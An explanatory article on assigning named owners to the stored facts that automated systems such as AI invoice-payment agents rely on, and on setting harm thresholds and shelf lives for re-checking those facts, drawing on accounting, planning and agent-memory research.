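# Named owners for the facts behind automated decisions, and thresholds for checking them again

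## How automated decisions depend on facts recorded earlier

An automated decision system pays a bill, stops a benefit or sends police an arrest alert by applying rules or a statistical model to stored information. A person or another system recorded most of that information earlier, often in a different department and for a different purpose, and the decision system treats it as still true. If the information is out of date or was never correct, the software can run exactly as designed and still send money to a thief.

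To guard against this kind of error, organisations can name a person responsible for each important fact. They can also require someone to check the fact again before the system acts if the possible harm exceeds a set level. These methods come from different fields and have mostly developed separately.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses a software agent to pay its suppliers. An agent here is a program that carries out a task of several steps without a person directing each one. It is now usually a large language model with access to other software. An invoice for $40,000 arrives from a firm that has sold the company pumps for six years. The agent reads the invoice, finds the supplier in the company's files, matches the invoice to an order and sends the money.

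The payment is right only if the bank account on file belongs to the supplier, the pumps arrived, the price is the one the two firms agreed, and the manager who approved the purchase had the authority to approve that much. Each of these is a *claim*, a factual statement that an automated action relies on. The agent did not observe any of these facts itself. It relies on database entries, and each entry has an *originator*, the person or body that first recorded the claim.

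| Claim | Originator | How it could be false on the day of payment |
|---|---|---|
| The account belongs to the supplier | Accounts clerk who typed in the details | A fraudster supplied the details, or the supplier has changed banks |
| The goods arrived | Warehouse worker who scanned the delivery | Two crates were missing and the note about them stayed on paper |
| The price was agreed | Buyer who copied it from the contract | The firms have since renegotiated |
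| The approver had authority | Finance officer who set the spending limit | The approver moved to another job in March |

All four are *material claims*, meaning that if any one were false, the company should not pay, should pay a different sum, or would lose more by paying. The supplier's industry code, in the same file, is also a claim, but it is not material because the right payment is the same whether or not the code is correct.

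Companies already run systems much like this one. In October 2026, Smith reported for Bloomberg in *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* that Visa and two billing companies, BILL and Billtrust, had begun a pilot in which AI agents start and complete business invoice payments without human authentication. PYMNTS reported in *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* that an agent from Coupa, which sells purchasing software, prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks of live use, but a human or a separate system had to approve the release of the money.

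In the pump example, the clerk who typed the account number has no idea which payments will later depend on it, and the agent has no way to tell a number the clerk confirmed by telephone from one the clerk pasted from an email. When people made the payments, some of them supplied the missing information from memory. TechRadar's *The accountability gap behind one of AI's biggest risks*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Storyblok, describes a salesperson who knew the pricing page was out of date and quoted the real price instead. Storyblok sells tools for managing such pages, and the piece offers anecdotes, not data. But its observation that companies usually know who publishes information and seldom know who must keep it correct applies well beyond websites. An accounts clerk who had heard that the pump firm was changing banks would have paused before paying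 the invoice, but the agent will do so only if somebody has recorded that news where it can use it.

### How a claim comes to be false

Some claims are already false when they are recorded. In Baltimore, a fraudster got the city to redirect a payment meant for a regular contractor of its public works department. City officials told The Baltimore Banner that the person had submitted all the documents needed to change a bank account, and that the employees involved had broken no city policy. The only test that exposed the false claim compared it with something outside the paperwork. The receiving bank noticed that the name on the account did not match the company the city meant to pay.

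Other claims start out true. A *stale claim* is one that was true, or that the organisation accepted, when somebody recorded it, but that no longer matches the world. The stored entry doesn't change when it goes stale, and news of what changed in the world often reaches the organisation in a form that doesn't mention the entry. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on this difficulty. In one example, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't mention commuting, but an assistant that then plans a week of cycling has missed something obvious. Across 400 such scenarios, placed within long conversation histories, the best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer systems have since replaced, so the figure may well understate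 what an agent can do today.

The models often failed to act on new evidence in their input, and they tended to accept an outdated fact when the question was worded as if it were still true. An instruction to pay the pump supplier "at its usual account" is worded in the same way. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because the contradicting remark was always somewhere in the model's input. In a real organisation, the correction may be in a system the agent never reads. Similarly, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that before the US strike on the school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, an analyst's note of changes at the site went into a system with no link to the main targeting database.

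A claim can also become misleading by losing its caveats between the originator and the action. Suppose the warehouse worker writes "ten crates, two with broken seals, not opened". The delivery database has a single field for this, which allows only "received" or "not received", and the worker picks "received". *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same loss between software components. One component may hold conflicting evidence, but the interface accepts only one value, and later components treat that value as settled. Instructions can weaken too. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives the case of a document that lacks a security approval. After one agent hands over to the next, the gap is still on record, but resolving it before sending the document is no longer presented as mandatory. In the invoice case, "do not pay until the buyer confirms the price" would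 become "price query open", which is accurate but doesn't prevent payment.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how quickly claims change as language models pass them on. They took statements that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted and passed each one through a chain of five models, each writing a summary for the next. When the five models were all different, 93.5% of the statements still had their original meaning after the first step and 31.3% after the fifth. By then, about a fifth of the outputs contradicted the original statement. When the same model was used at all five steps, 62.7% of the statements still had their original meaning at the end.

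The experiment used small open models, with roughly four to eight billion parameters. The task may also have made the results worse, because the prompt asked for a "verified" summary but supplied nothing to verify against, which encourages a model to settle the matter by itself. The decline would probably be less steep in a commercial payment system. But the experiment shows that a claim can turn into a different claim as it is passed along, even if no participant lies or makes a large mistake.

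### Why a good model, an approval or a known source is not enough

An agent may pay the wrong account even though it read the invoice correctly, matched it to the right order and applied every rule, because the account number on file was false. People will naturally suspect the agent, but retraining its model would leave the false number in the file, and the next program to read the file would use it.

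Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that agent software commonly confuses how a piece of information arrived with why anyone should believe it. For example, the invoice agent might call a tool named "supplier check" that is just another language model giving its opinion that the account looks legitimate. The agent then stores that opinion as an observation, with the same standing as a confirmation from the bank. They argue that using a stronger model does not help, because it adds no new evidence. They propose labelling tools by kind, so that database queries, sensors and calculations on their results may count as observations, but a language model's output may not.

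The argument rests on assumptions about how developers usually build agents, not on an experiment, and it seems to overstate the reliability of databases. A query that returns the supplier's account number retrieves what a clerk entered, without checking it with the bank. The argument also slightly understates what models can do, since a better one may detect that two documents in its input contradict each other. But no model can detect a change of bank that reached the company in a letter nobody scanned.

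Approval raises a similar problem. Coupa's agent prepared 2,395 payments, which went out in 14 batches of about 171 each. Whoever releases a batch of that size decides that the payments may go ahead, but probably has not just confirmed the bank account for each one. The safeguards that Visa lists for its pilot have the same limit. They include an authenticated agent acting for an identified buyer, controls tied to the customer's approved instruction, and a payment path tied to the specific invoice. These safeguards help establish who is paying and on whose instruction, but they would not reveal that the pumps never arrived.

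BILL does have a separate feature that checks the invoices themselves and flags those that depart from a vendor's billing history. In its 2026 fiscal year, the company flagged around $1.5 billion in customer payments for mistakes or unusual activity, according to The Paypers' *BILL launches agentic AI tools for SMB finance teams*. Comparing an invoice with earlier ones will catch a bill for ten times the normal amount, but it will miss an overcharge that has been there since the first invoice.

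Accountants have long distinguished approval from accuracy. The internal-control framework of COSO, a committee sponsored by US accounting and auditing bodies, treats the price in a company's supplier file as a matter of accuracy. The framework treats approval by someone with authority as a matter of validity, which means that the transaction really happened and followed the prescribed procedure. A payment can therefore be valid even if the price on file is wrong.

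Knowing where a claim came from is useful, but people easily mistake it for knowing that the claim is true. *Provenance* is the recorded history of a claim's origin and of what people and systems have done to it since. Cao and Dou ran their chains a second time with provenance attached, giving each model the claim along with its source, evidence, history and a note on whether anything supported it. This time, 95.7% of the statements kept their meaning through the mixed chain, and 97.0% through the chains of a single model. The experiment did not separate the effect of the history from that of the format, which gave the claim its own field and so made it easier to copy. The statements were unsupported, and provenance kept them intact and labelled, but as Cao and Dou point out, their framework does not verify anything. A flawless history of the pump supplier's account number, with the clerk's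 name, the date and every later copy, would not show that the supplier had closed the account last week. To find that out, somebody has to carry out a *re-verification*, which means checking the stored claim against current evidence before acting on it.

### Who answers for the claim, and when to check it again

Two questions therefore hang over every material claim. Who answers for it? And when must somebody check it again?

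The *claim owner* is the named person who is responsible for a claim being true and current and has the power to correct it. The claim owner need not be the originator, who may have left the company years ago, and is usually not the *action owner*, the named person responsible for the automated action that uses the claim. In the running example, the head of supplier accounts might own the bank details, while a payments manager owns the agent's payments. The claim owner's name belongs in the *claim record*, a stored entry that holds the claim along with its source, its date, its last check and the actions that depend on it.

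*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when nobody has settled responsibility beforehand, each party blames another after something goes wrong. It argues that responsibility cannot be assigned without detailed provenance. For stored facts, provenance alone is unlikely to be enough. A log may show that a clerk entered a supplier's account number and an overnight program copied it, but not whose job it was to find out that the supplier had moved its account.

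When to check a fact again depends on what the agent is about to do with it, as well as on the stored record. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a delivery address that the user supplied sixty days ago. Nothing has contradicted the address, and the system's recorded confidence in it is 0.72. With this same record, the agent should simply use the address if it is posting routine documents, but if it is sending something valuable, it should confirm the address first and decline to send if it cannot.

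The *consequence threshold* is the level of possible harm above which a claim must pass re-verification before the action goes ahead. An organisation can calculate it from the cost of a check, the chance that the claim is false, and the loss if it is. The *shelf life* of a checked claim is how long the organisation may use it for a given kind of action before checking it again. Bank details confirmed in the spring might be recent enough to pay a $400 invoice in the autumn, but not one for $400,000. The *gate* is the step in the pipeline that applies these rules. It lets the action through, sends a claim for checking, or holds the action. An *override* is a named person's recorded decision to make a payment that the gate would have held.

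Either method is weak without the other. An owner with no rule about when to check will tend to check when there is time, and a gate that requires a check achieves little if nobody is responsible for doing it. The two methods seldom appear together because they come from different fields. Accountability for records comes from accounting and internal control, while the reasoning behind thresholds comes from decision theory. Wang and colleagues trace the central idea of that reasoning, that information is worth getting only if it could change what one does, to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

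A few standards come close to combining named owners with thresholds for rechecking. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, addresses both in one chapter. Managers must assign accountability for the custody and use of records, and controls should be stronger where risk is higher, with several levels of approval for riskier transactions. The standard also lists checks of identity and eligibility before payment. But responsibility for the custody of a record is different from responsibility for its accuracy, and the standard scales controls to transactions and processes rather than to individual facts.

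Aviation comes closer, with one set of procedures covering both the origin and the checking of each item of data. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, warns in its standard for aeronautical data that corrupt or late data can affect the safety of flight. Its accompanying procedures, as EUROCONTROL reproduces them, require a record of every organisation that originates, transmits or alters a piece of data, with the action taken and the date and time. They also require collected data to be verified against set requirements for accuracy, resolution and integrity. However, the record lists organisations rather than people, and the verification rule applies when data is collected, which may be long before a pilot relies on it.

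## Finding the claims an action depends on and deciding which are material

A supplier file may hold fifty entries about the pump firm, most of which have no bearing on whether the agent should pay the $40,000 invoice. Somebody has to pick out the important ones before anyone can own them or set a threshold for checking them again. Importance depends on the action, so reading the file alone isn't enough to identify them. For example, the firm's bank account matters a great deal when the agent is making a payment, but is irrelevant when it is requesting a new catalogue.

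Wang and colleagues, who gave the example of the sixty-day-old delivery address, also showed this by experiment. They gave their software the same four stored facts each time, about a contact's phone number, mobile service, Wi-Fi and low-battery mode, and changed only the proposed action. The software picked out the phone number and mobile service for sending a text message, and Wi-Fi and low-battery mode for changing the Wi-Fi setting.

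### Working back from the action

Starting from the action, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Write down the exact action with every value filled in: this sum, to this account, for this invoice, against this order.
2. List what must hold for the action to be right. Wang and colleagues ask whether the system can carry it out, whether its values are correct, and whether the rules permit it. For the invoice, that means an open account, the right payee and sum, and an approver with authority.
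3. Trace each condition back to the stored claim that the agent relies on. Some conditions lead to two claims and some lead to none, which is worth knowing in itself.
4. Suppose each claim false while everything else stays the same. Ask whether the company should still make exactly this payment and, if it did, how much more it would lose.
5. Repeat the test on pairs of claims that seemed not to matter singly.

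The procedure narrows a large set of stored items to a small one. Wang and colleagues call a memory *relevant* if its meaning relates to the task, *action-supporting* if it supports one of the conditions the action must meet, and *critical* if an error in it would materially change the loss from going ahead. Each category in their scheme falls within the one before it. The pump firm's industry code is only relevant. The bank account is critical, but the email address to which the agent sends notice of payment is only action-supporting, because a mistake there would just mean that somebody has to make a phone call.

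A critical memory is almost the same as a material claim. The formal definition counts a memory as critical if replacing its stored value with the true value changes the loss. Taken literally, this means a correct memory is never critical, because replacing it changes nothing. A company listing its material claims in advance doesn't know which ones are wrong, so it has to ask of each whether the loss would change if that claim were wrong.

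The outermost set causes more trouble in practice. Wang and colleagues equate relevant memories with those that a search of the store returns, but a search can miss a claim the action depends on. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* that a scheduled meeting may depend on a travel plan that shares no vocabulary with it. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tests AI agents for this weakness by pairing a direct question about a stored fact with an indirect one whose answer should change because of that fact. An agent that passes the first and fails the second has the fact in memory but did not recall it when it was needed. Search results are therefore a reasonable source of candidate claims, but they are not sufficient on their own.

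### The flip test

Wang and colleagues used a simulator to find out which claims an action depends on. They began with a simulated state in which all the conditions held and executed the agent's proposed action. Then they made one premise false, ran the action again, and recorded a direct dependency if the outcome changed.

They froze the action throughout so the agent could not revise its plan. An agent that could revise its plan might notice the missing phone signal and send an email instead. The test would then measure how well the agent adapts, rather than what the original action depended on.

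Some claims affect a decision only in combination. Suppose the company's rules let either of two managers approve a $40,000 payment, and both have signed. The payment is still permitted if one of them turns out to lack authority, but not if both do. Testing each manager's authority separately would make both claims seem immaterial. Wang and colleagues therefore took pairs of premises that made no difference individually, flipped both, and recorded a joint dependency if the outcome changed.

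They stopped at pairs, so they would still miss a condition with three independent supports. They had to stop somewhere because twenty claims make 190 pairs but more than a million possible combinations. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which judges memories by whether including them improves an agent's answer, likewise rules out testing every subset and relies on a few targeted trials.

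Wang, Zhao and colleagues handle backup support differently. Their software, StateGraph, tests whether a conclusion would still hold without one premise if all the other evidence stayed the same. It labels the dependency strict if the conclusion would fail, weak if the premise contributes but the conclusion would hold without it, and none if the two are merely related. The label applies only to the evidence available at the time. If one of the two managers leaves the company, the other's authority becomes essential, and somebody should run the test again.

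In the researchers' own trials, when they removed this question and let the software treat every candidate link as a real dependency, the rate at which it wrongly discarded sound entries rose from 5.2% to 19.0%. Removing only the search for backup support raised the rate to 21.0%. The benchmark had only 50 cases, all written by the researchers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is what one would expect.

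An accounts department can't run the test by sending $40,000 to the wrong bank. It has to do it on paper or in a test copy of the payment system, and the answers will be only as good as the knowledge of the people giving them.

### Testing the four invoice claims

If the account number is false, the company should not make the payment, because it could lose the whole $40,000 and still owe the supplier that amount. If two of ten equally valuable crates are missing, it should withhold $8,000 or wait. Paying in full would be a smaller mistake, since a supplier it has used for six years will probably give credit for the missing goods.

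The price is harder to test because it can be wrong by any amount. If the firms have renegotiated the bill down to $38,000, the company overpays by $2,000. If the true figure is $39,997, the $3 difference doesn't justify delaying the payment. So whoever runs the test has to specify which error they are testing, and the largest plausible one is probably the safest choice.

The approver's authority can be material even when a mistake about it would lose the company no money. Suppose the approver lost that authority in March, but the pumps arrived, the price is right and the money reaches the right firm. The right action still changes, because someone with authority must approve the payment first. A test that counted only money would drop this claim. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulator by counting a policy violation as a loss, along with a wrong recipient and a failed task.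 They note that people must set the loss by hand when no written policy or measurable consequence determines it, and that a badly chosen figure can shift the boundary between acting and declining without anyone noticing.

### Why accountants rejected a fixed percentage

Financial reporting has dealt for decades with how large an error must be before it counts. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies' accounts, describe a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4%. Its managers and auditor decide that the errors are immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%. The staff say that managers and auditors may not assume errors are immaterial just because they fall below that threshold. A 5% rule of thumb is acceptable as a first step, but it cannot replace an analysis of the circumstances.

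Their main reason is that materiality concerns the person who relies on the figures. Under the accounting definition they quote, an error is material if correcting it would probably have changed or influenced a reasonable reader's judgement. A small error can do that, for example by turning a loss into a profit, hiding a breach of a loan agreement, triggering a manager's bonus or concealing an unlawful transaction. The claim about the approver's authority is material for much the same reason, even though the sum at stake is zero.

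Publishing a cut-off also encourages people to stay just below it. According to the SEC's announcement of the bulletin, its chairman had promised guidance because companies were increasingly using "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings. Similarly, in accounts payable, a fraudster who learns that nobody looks closely at invoices below $10,000 can send five for $8,000 each.

The bulletin also requires companies to consider errors both separately and together. The flip test, as described so far, looks at only one action at a time. Suppose the agent adds an outdated freight charge, $15 too high, to each of 3,000 invoices a year. No single payment would be worth stopping, but the company loses $45,000, more than the entire pump invoice. Because an automated system repeats its errors, the test should cover a year's worth of similar actions as well as a single one. Errors in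 opposite directions also can't excuse each other. Under the bulletin, a material overstatement of revenue is misleading even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit unchanged.

The analogy is limited because an investor weighs a whole set of accounts, while a payment agent may act on one field. The accounting standard-setters whom the bulletin quotes also held that only people with all the facts can judge materiality properly, but an automated system is meant to run without people. A company can still have people judge materiality in advance for each kind of action and leave the software to apply their judgement.

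### Load-bearing assumptions

Around 1990, researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, developed a planning method for the US Army that comes closer to the flip test. Planners start with an existing plan and look for the assumptions it depends on. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, call an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the organisation's plans or operations, though they admit that this is not the usual meaning of the word. For example, the Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and spent heavily on preparing to do so. This assumption was not important in their sense, because the Army's operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was important, because the plan would fail if they did not.

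Dewar's later book of the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing". The method also asks whether an assumption is vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could overturn it within the period of the plan. Keeping these two questions separate is useful for payments too. The pump firm's account number is material even if it is very unlikely to have changed. That likelihood affects how often to check the number, but not whether it belongs on the list.

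Dewar and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their definition of an assumption. They classed "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as a judgement, although it looks like a fact, because it rests on indirect measurement. They especially wanted to find judgements that an organisation had come to treat as facts. An organisation can come to treat an account number this way simply because it has been in a database for six years. The parallel is not exact, since Dewar (2002), in *A taxonomy of assumptions*, defines a planning assumption as a judgement about the future, whereas most of the invoice claims concern the present.

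### Claims that nobody wrote down

In the Army case, the researchers and the plan's developers agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 stated in the documents and eight implicit. Looking back at the nine they printed as examples, Dewar and colleagues judged that only the implicit ones were arguably important. The sample is small and the judgment is a matter of opinion, but it suggests that listing only the assumptions a document states may miss the most important ones.

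Paying the invoice also depends on an unstated assumption that the company hasn't already paid it, which isn't among the four claims. The agent infers this because the ledger shows no payment, so there may be no entry to trace and no clerk who recorded it. Step 2 of the procedure should identify this claim if somebody thinks to ask what would make the payment wrong even if every value in it were right.

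In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) had a language model, GPT-5.5, read an assistant's draft replies and list the beliefs about the user that each depended on. The model identified the outdated belief in 88% of cases when the user's question asked about it directly, and in every case when the question took it for granted. It identified only 38% when the draft relied on the belief without stating it, as in a plan for a weekend in a city the user had left. That rate fell to 13% when the model was given examples or asked to reason step by step.

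To fix this, they also worked in the opposite direction, taking each fact known to have changed and asking whether the draft was still consistent with it. This roughly doubled the share of unstated beliefs that a mid-sized model caught. When an approver changes jobs, a company can likewise ask which payments relied on that person still having the old authority.

Claims inside software are harder to find. A programmer may have written a tax rate or a list of approved countries directly into the payment code, and a language model may apply a rule it absorbed in training, so step 3 turns up no database entry for either. Dewar describes the same problem in organisations, where assumptions that planners once stated openly get buried in standard procedures until nobody can challenge them. People can fix this by creating an entry for the buried claim and, where possible, making the software read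 the value from there. This works for a tax rate in code, but a trained model is more difficult. People can test its behaviour, but they are unlikely to compile a complete list of the assumptions it relies on.

### How much of the list software can find

Several groups have measured how well software finds claims or dependencies. *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (2026) measured this on an organisation's security documents. In *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026) asked language models to identify the earlier design decisions that a later one depended on. They used a flip test, counting an earlier decision only if reversing it would force a review of the later one. In the table, recall is the share of true items that the software found, and precision is the share of its suggestions that were right.

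| Source | What the software looked for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Critical premises of an action, familiar tools | 100% | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same, in an unfamiliar domain | 92.45% | 98.66% |
| *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* | Claims in security documents | 80% | 87% |
| Sandulu and colleagues, best-scoring model | Earlier decisions behind a design decision | 87.4% | 73.8% |
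| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | Candidate dependencies between remembered facts | 62.5% | not given |

The high figures come from simulated phone tasks, where each tool has a fixed specification and an action has few premises. The lower rows are probably a better guide to supplier payments, which are messier, although newer models may well do better.

Missing even a few critical premises can let harmful actions through. On familiar tools, a language model working alone found 94.65% of the critical premises, and the gate that used its list let a harmful action through in 10.76% of cases. When Wang and colleagues added rules drawn from the tools' specifications, the combination found every critical premise and the gate let no harmful actions through. But on unfamiliar tools, the rules by themselves found only 12.58% of the critical premises. For a well-understood action such as paying an invoice,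 these results favour a checklist written by people, with a language model looking for additions. If neither the people nor the model proposes a premise, the flip test can't recover it, because the test only removes items from the list.

Sandulu and colleagues' results show the opposite problem, that a model can suggest too many premises. Of the 58 premises whose type their two AI annotators agreed on, 16 were implicit, meaning that the later document never referred to them. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, one model's recall of implicit premises rose from 67% to 94%, but its precision fell from 68% to 62%. Part of the gain came from making more guesses, since a crude word-matching method improved by 69% as much when allowed the same number. Without reasoning, the model made 46 distinct wrong suggestions, 32 of which were decisions on the same topic that the later decision did not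 depend on.

Longer lists need more upkeep. Dewar estimates that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them harmless, and Dewar and colleagues remark that 2,000 important ones "is clearly too many". They suggest shortening such a list by requiring a larger change of plan before an assumption counts as important. Securities law sets a similar limit, which spares shareholders a great deal of trivial information. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* reports that at an SEC advisory meeting in March 2024, the lawyer John White stressed that companies must disclose what a reasonable person *would* find important, not what one *could*.

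Dewar and colleagues advise erring on the side of inclusion when cutting the list. They also want the organisation's leaders to make the cuts, or at least authorise them, because leaders will no longer hear about the danger posed by any assumption that planners drop. In the pump company, a clerk who thinks the approver's authority is too minor to track should take the matter to the payments manager, who owns the action.

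## What a claim record contains and how corrections reach every use

The company's supplier file holds the pump firm's account number, but it has no place to record who supplied the number, when anyone last confirmed it, or a rumour that the firm is changing banks. A claim record holds all of these, and each material claim needs its own. Here is one for the bank account, with invented details.

| Field | What goes in it | Entry for the pump firm |
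|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that a check could prove false | Account ending 4471 belongs to the pump firm |
| Source | The document, person or system it came from | Bank details form signed by the firm's finance director |
| Originator | Whoever first recorded it | Tom Reyes, accounts clerk (left in 2023) |
| Owner | The person who answers for it now | Anna Whitlock, head of supplier accounts |
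| Date recorded | When it entered the system | 12 October 2020 |
| Last check | Date, method and checker | 14 April 2026, call to the number in the 2020 contract, Priya Nair |
| Shelf life | How long a check lasts, by kind of action | One year for payments up to $1,000, 30 days above that |
| Known doubts | Unresolved evidence against the claim | 3 November 2026: a buyer heard that the firm is changing banks |
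| Dependent actions | Everything that relies on the claim | Invoice payments, monthly maintenance fee, approved-payee list at the company's bank |
| Replaced by | The record that took over from this one | None |

Based on this record, the agent should not pay a $40,000 invoice in December 2026, because the April check expired after 30 days and nobody has followed up the rumour. An agent that read only the account number would miss both problems.

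A claim needs to be worded so that somebody can test it. A bank can confirm or deny that a particular account belongs to a particular firm, but "The supplier's details are correct" covers fifty entries and would be false if one fax number were wrong. The record should give the method of the last check beside its date, because calling a number in the contract provides much better evidence than replying to the email that supplied the account details. The shelf lives in the example are placeholders, and a company would have to work out its own.

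The field for known doubts helps prevent the loss of details, as happened when ten crates, two with broken seals, were recorded only as "received". But the field helps only if the gate uses it, and a doubt recorded in a free-text note that nobody reads before payment offers no protection.

### What a provenance standard covers

A claim's source, originator and date are part of its provenance. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a standard vocabulary for provenance called the PROV data model, edited by Luc Moreau and Paolo Missier.

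PROV describes history with three kinds of thing. An *entity* is an item such as a document or a database entry. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, so the term is much broader than "AI agent". The pump firm's signed form and the database entry are both entities. Typing in the number was an activity that used the form and generated the entry, and Tom Reyes was the agent associated with that activity. PROV's *attribution* relation links the entry directly to Reyes. If an overnight program copies the entry into the payment system, the copy is a new entity derived from the old one.

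All these relations describe what has already happened. The attribution to Reyes stays correct after Reyes leaves the company and after the pump firm closes the account. PROV can record that a new entity revises an old one, but only after somebody has made the revision. It has no standard relation for the person who must keep an entry true. A company can add its own, since PROV allows extra attributes, but other organisations' software won't be able to interpret it. Aviation's record of every organisation that transmits or alters an item of data also covers only past events.

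Hu and colleagues want to use provenance to determine who is responsible for AI agents. Their scheme links each party to the technical components it develops, deploys or maintains. But those components are models and tools, while the head of supplier accounts maintains a fact that several of them use.

### Assumptions logs in UK government

British government analysts keep something closer to a claim record. *The AQuA Book* (2025) is the Government Analysis Function's guidance on quality assurance for people who produce or commission analysis for government. It says an assumptions log should describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. The book defines "should" to mean that analysts must comply or explain why they haven't.

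The book also suggests a "sunset date" for some data, after which analysts should refresh or review it. This resembles a shelf life, except that a single date applies to every use. Ownership gets less attention. A list of documents that may accompany finished work includes logs of data and assumptions with their source, ownership and reliability, but the list doesn't explain what an owner has to do.

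Many logs rate each assumption red, amber or green. *Assumptions and caveats log*, a 2021 template for a GOV.UK data project, gives each assumption two ratings. It takes its definitions from the Home Office's analytical quality assurance team.

| Rating | Quality | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Reliable and well understood, up to recent validated data | Changing it has little or no effect on the results |
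| Amber | Some evidence, from a poor method to a good source a few years old | Relevant to the results but not critical |
| Red | Little evidence, perhaps only an opinion | Changing it would drastically alter the results |

The impact rating is a graded version of the materiality test, and the pump firm's account number would be rated red. The quality rating is less satisfactory because it combines how good the evidence was with how old it is. A careful check from three years ago and a sloppy one from last week could both be rated amber, even though the first needs a new phone call and the second needs a better method.

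Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft for government analysts, has more fields, including the next review date, the line of code where the assumption applies, and the other assumptions it depends on. The log has space for reviewers' names but no field for an owner. *Energy security and net zero modelling*, the page where the energy department (DESNZ) publishes its templates, describes an assumptions log with sources, methods, update dates and a sign-off process, but doesn't mention an owner either. DESNZ does ask for an owner for each entry in a project's issues register, in *Quality Assurance Guidance for models* (2025). An assumption that everyone accepts, and that is therefore not listed as an issue, may have only its approver's signature.

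### How a correction spreads

Suppose the rumour is true and the pump firm confirms a new account. The company can easily update the supplier file, but copies of the old number and conclusions based on it may be in several other places. If the company stores its dependencies as a graph, with a link from each claim to everything that relies on it, it can find them as follows.

1. Create a record for the new account and enter it in the old record's "replaced by" field.
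2. Follow the links forward from the old record and mark everything they reach as stale, which at this stage means only that it needs another look.
3. Hold any action that relies on a stale entry.
4. Recheck the marked entries, starting with those closest to the change. If an entry still holds, clear it, and clear whatever was stale only because of it.
5. Leave everything else alone.

Here the links lead to the approved-payee list, the monthly maintenance fee and Friday's batch of payments. Those three need the new number. The batch also links to the cash forecast, which doesn't change because the same sum will leave the company on the same day. Nobody has to recheck the pump firm's prices or its delivery records. If some payments went to the old account after it closed, the links also show which ones to chase.

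The method works only if someone reports that a claim has changed and that report reaches the right graph. The analyst's note about the school in Minab could not have triggered step 2 because it went into a system with no link to the targeting database.

Jon Doyle worked out the logic in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). His program stored the reasons for each of its beliefs. A belief was "in" if at least one set of reasons for it held, and "out" if none did. When a premise went out, the program followed the stored reasons forward and relabelled the beliefs that depended on it. A belief stayed in if another set of reasons for it still held. The program did not keep two beliefs in if their only support was each other.

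Those two refinements matter for anyone who fills in a "depends on" column by hand. In Best Practice and Impact's *Sample assumptions log*, a made-up example about university students, all ten other assumptions depend, directly or indirectly, on the assumption that all UK universities report to a central statistics agency, so a change to that one would mark the whole log as stale. Two entries, one about population coverage and one about accurate enrolment figures, depend on each other. A graph with this many dependencies saves no work, and the flip test from the previous section is a good way to remove some of them.

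Sometimes the people who rely on a fact don't control where it is stored. DESNZ's guidance for models suggests a "service-agreement" so that nobody changes important input data without warning. This can be anything from an informal understanding to a formal process. It is a low-tech substitute for a link in the graph, and may be the only substitute available between two companies.

### Separate grades for evidence and freshness

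Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) built a version of this, *EA-Graph*, for AI agents that write software. Suppose an agent confirms that a function gives the same results as a reference program and records the claim. Later, a new release of the reference program changes one number in a table the function uses. The code still compiles and no file is missing, but the recorded claim is now false.

EA-Graph stores a digital fingerprint of the exact content that the agent used to verify each claim. If the content no longer matches the fingerprint, the claim becomes stale. The strength of the evidence is graded separately, as *proven*, *partial* or *unknown*. A conclusion takes the lowest grade among its premises, and a language model's own proposal can't enter as proven. If any premise is stale, the software withholds the answer, however strong the original evidence was, and lists what has changed.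 Separating freshness from strength solves the problem with the amber rating, because an old, careful check would count as proven but stale, and a recent, sloppy one as partial but fresh.

The third verdict, besides "unaffected" and "affected", is *unprovable*. A claim is unprovable if something it depends on has changed and the new content isn't available. For example, the pump firm might write that it had left its bank but not yet send the new details. The old number would then be unsafe to use, and the company would have no new number to check, so it would do better to delay than to guess.

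Hsu and colleagues tested the idea on seven generated software projects, each with 96 functions that an earlier session had verified. A new release then changed about eighteen data values, swapped two steps in one function and withheld three definitions. An agent had to identify which earlier claims it could no longer support. The scores below are medians on a scale from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower the score.

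| What the agent had from the earlier session | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tied to their content | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Notes in prose | 0.270 | 0.971 |
| Nothing | 0.286 | 1.000 |

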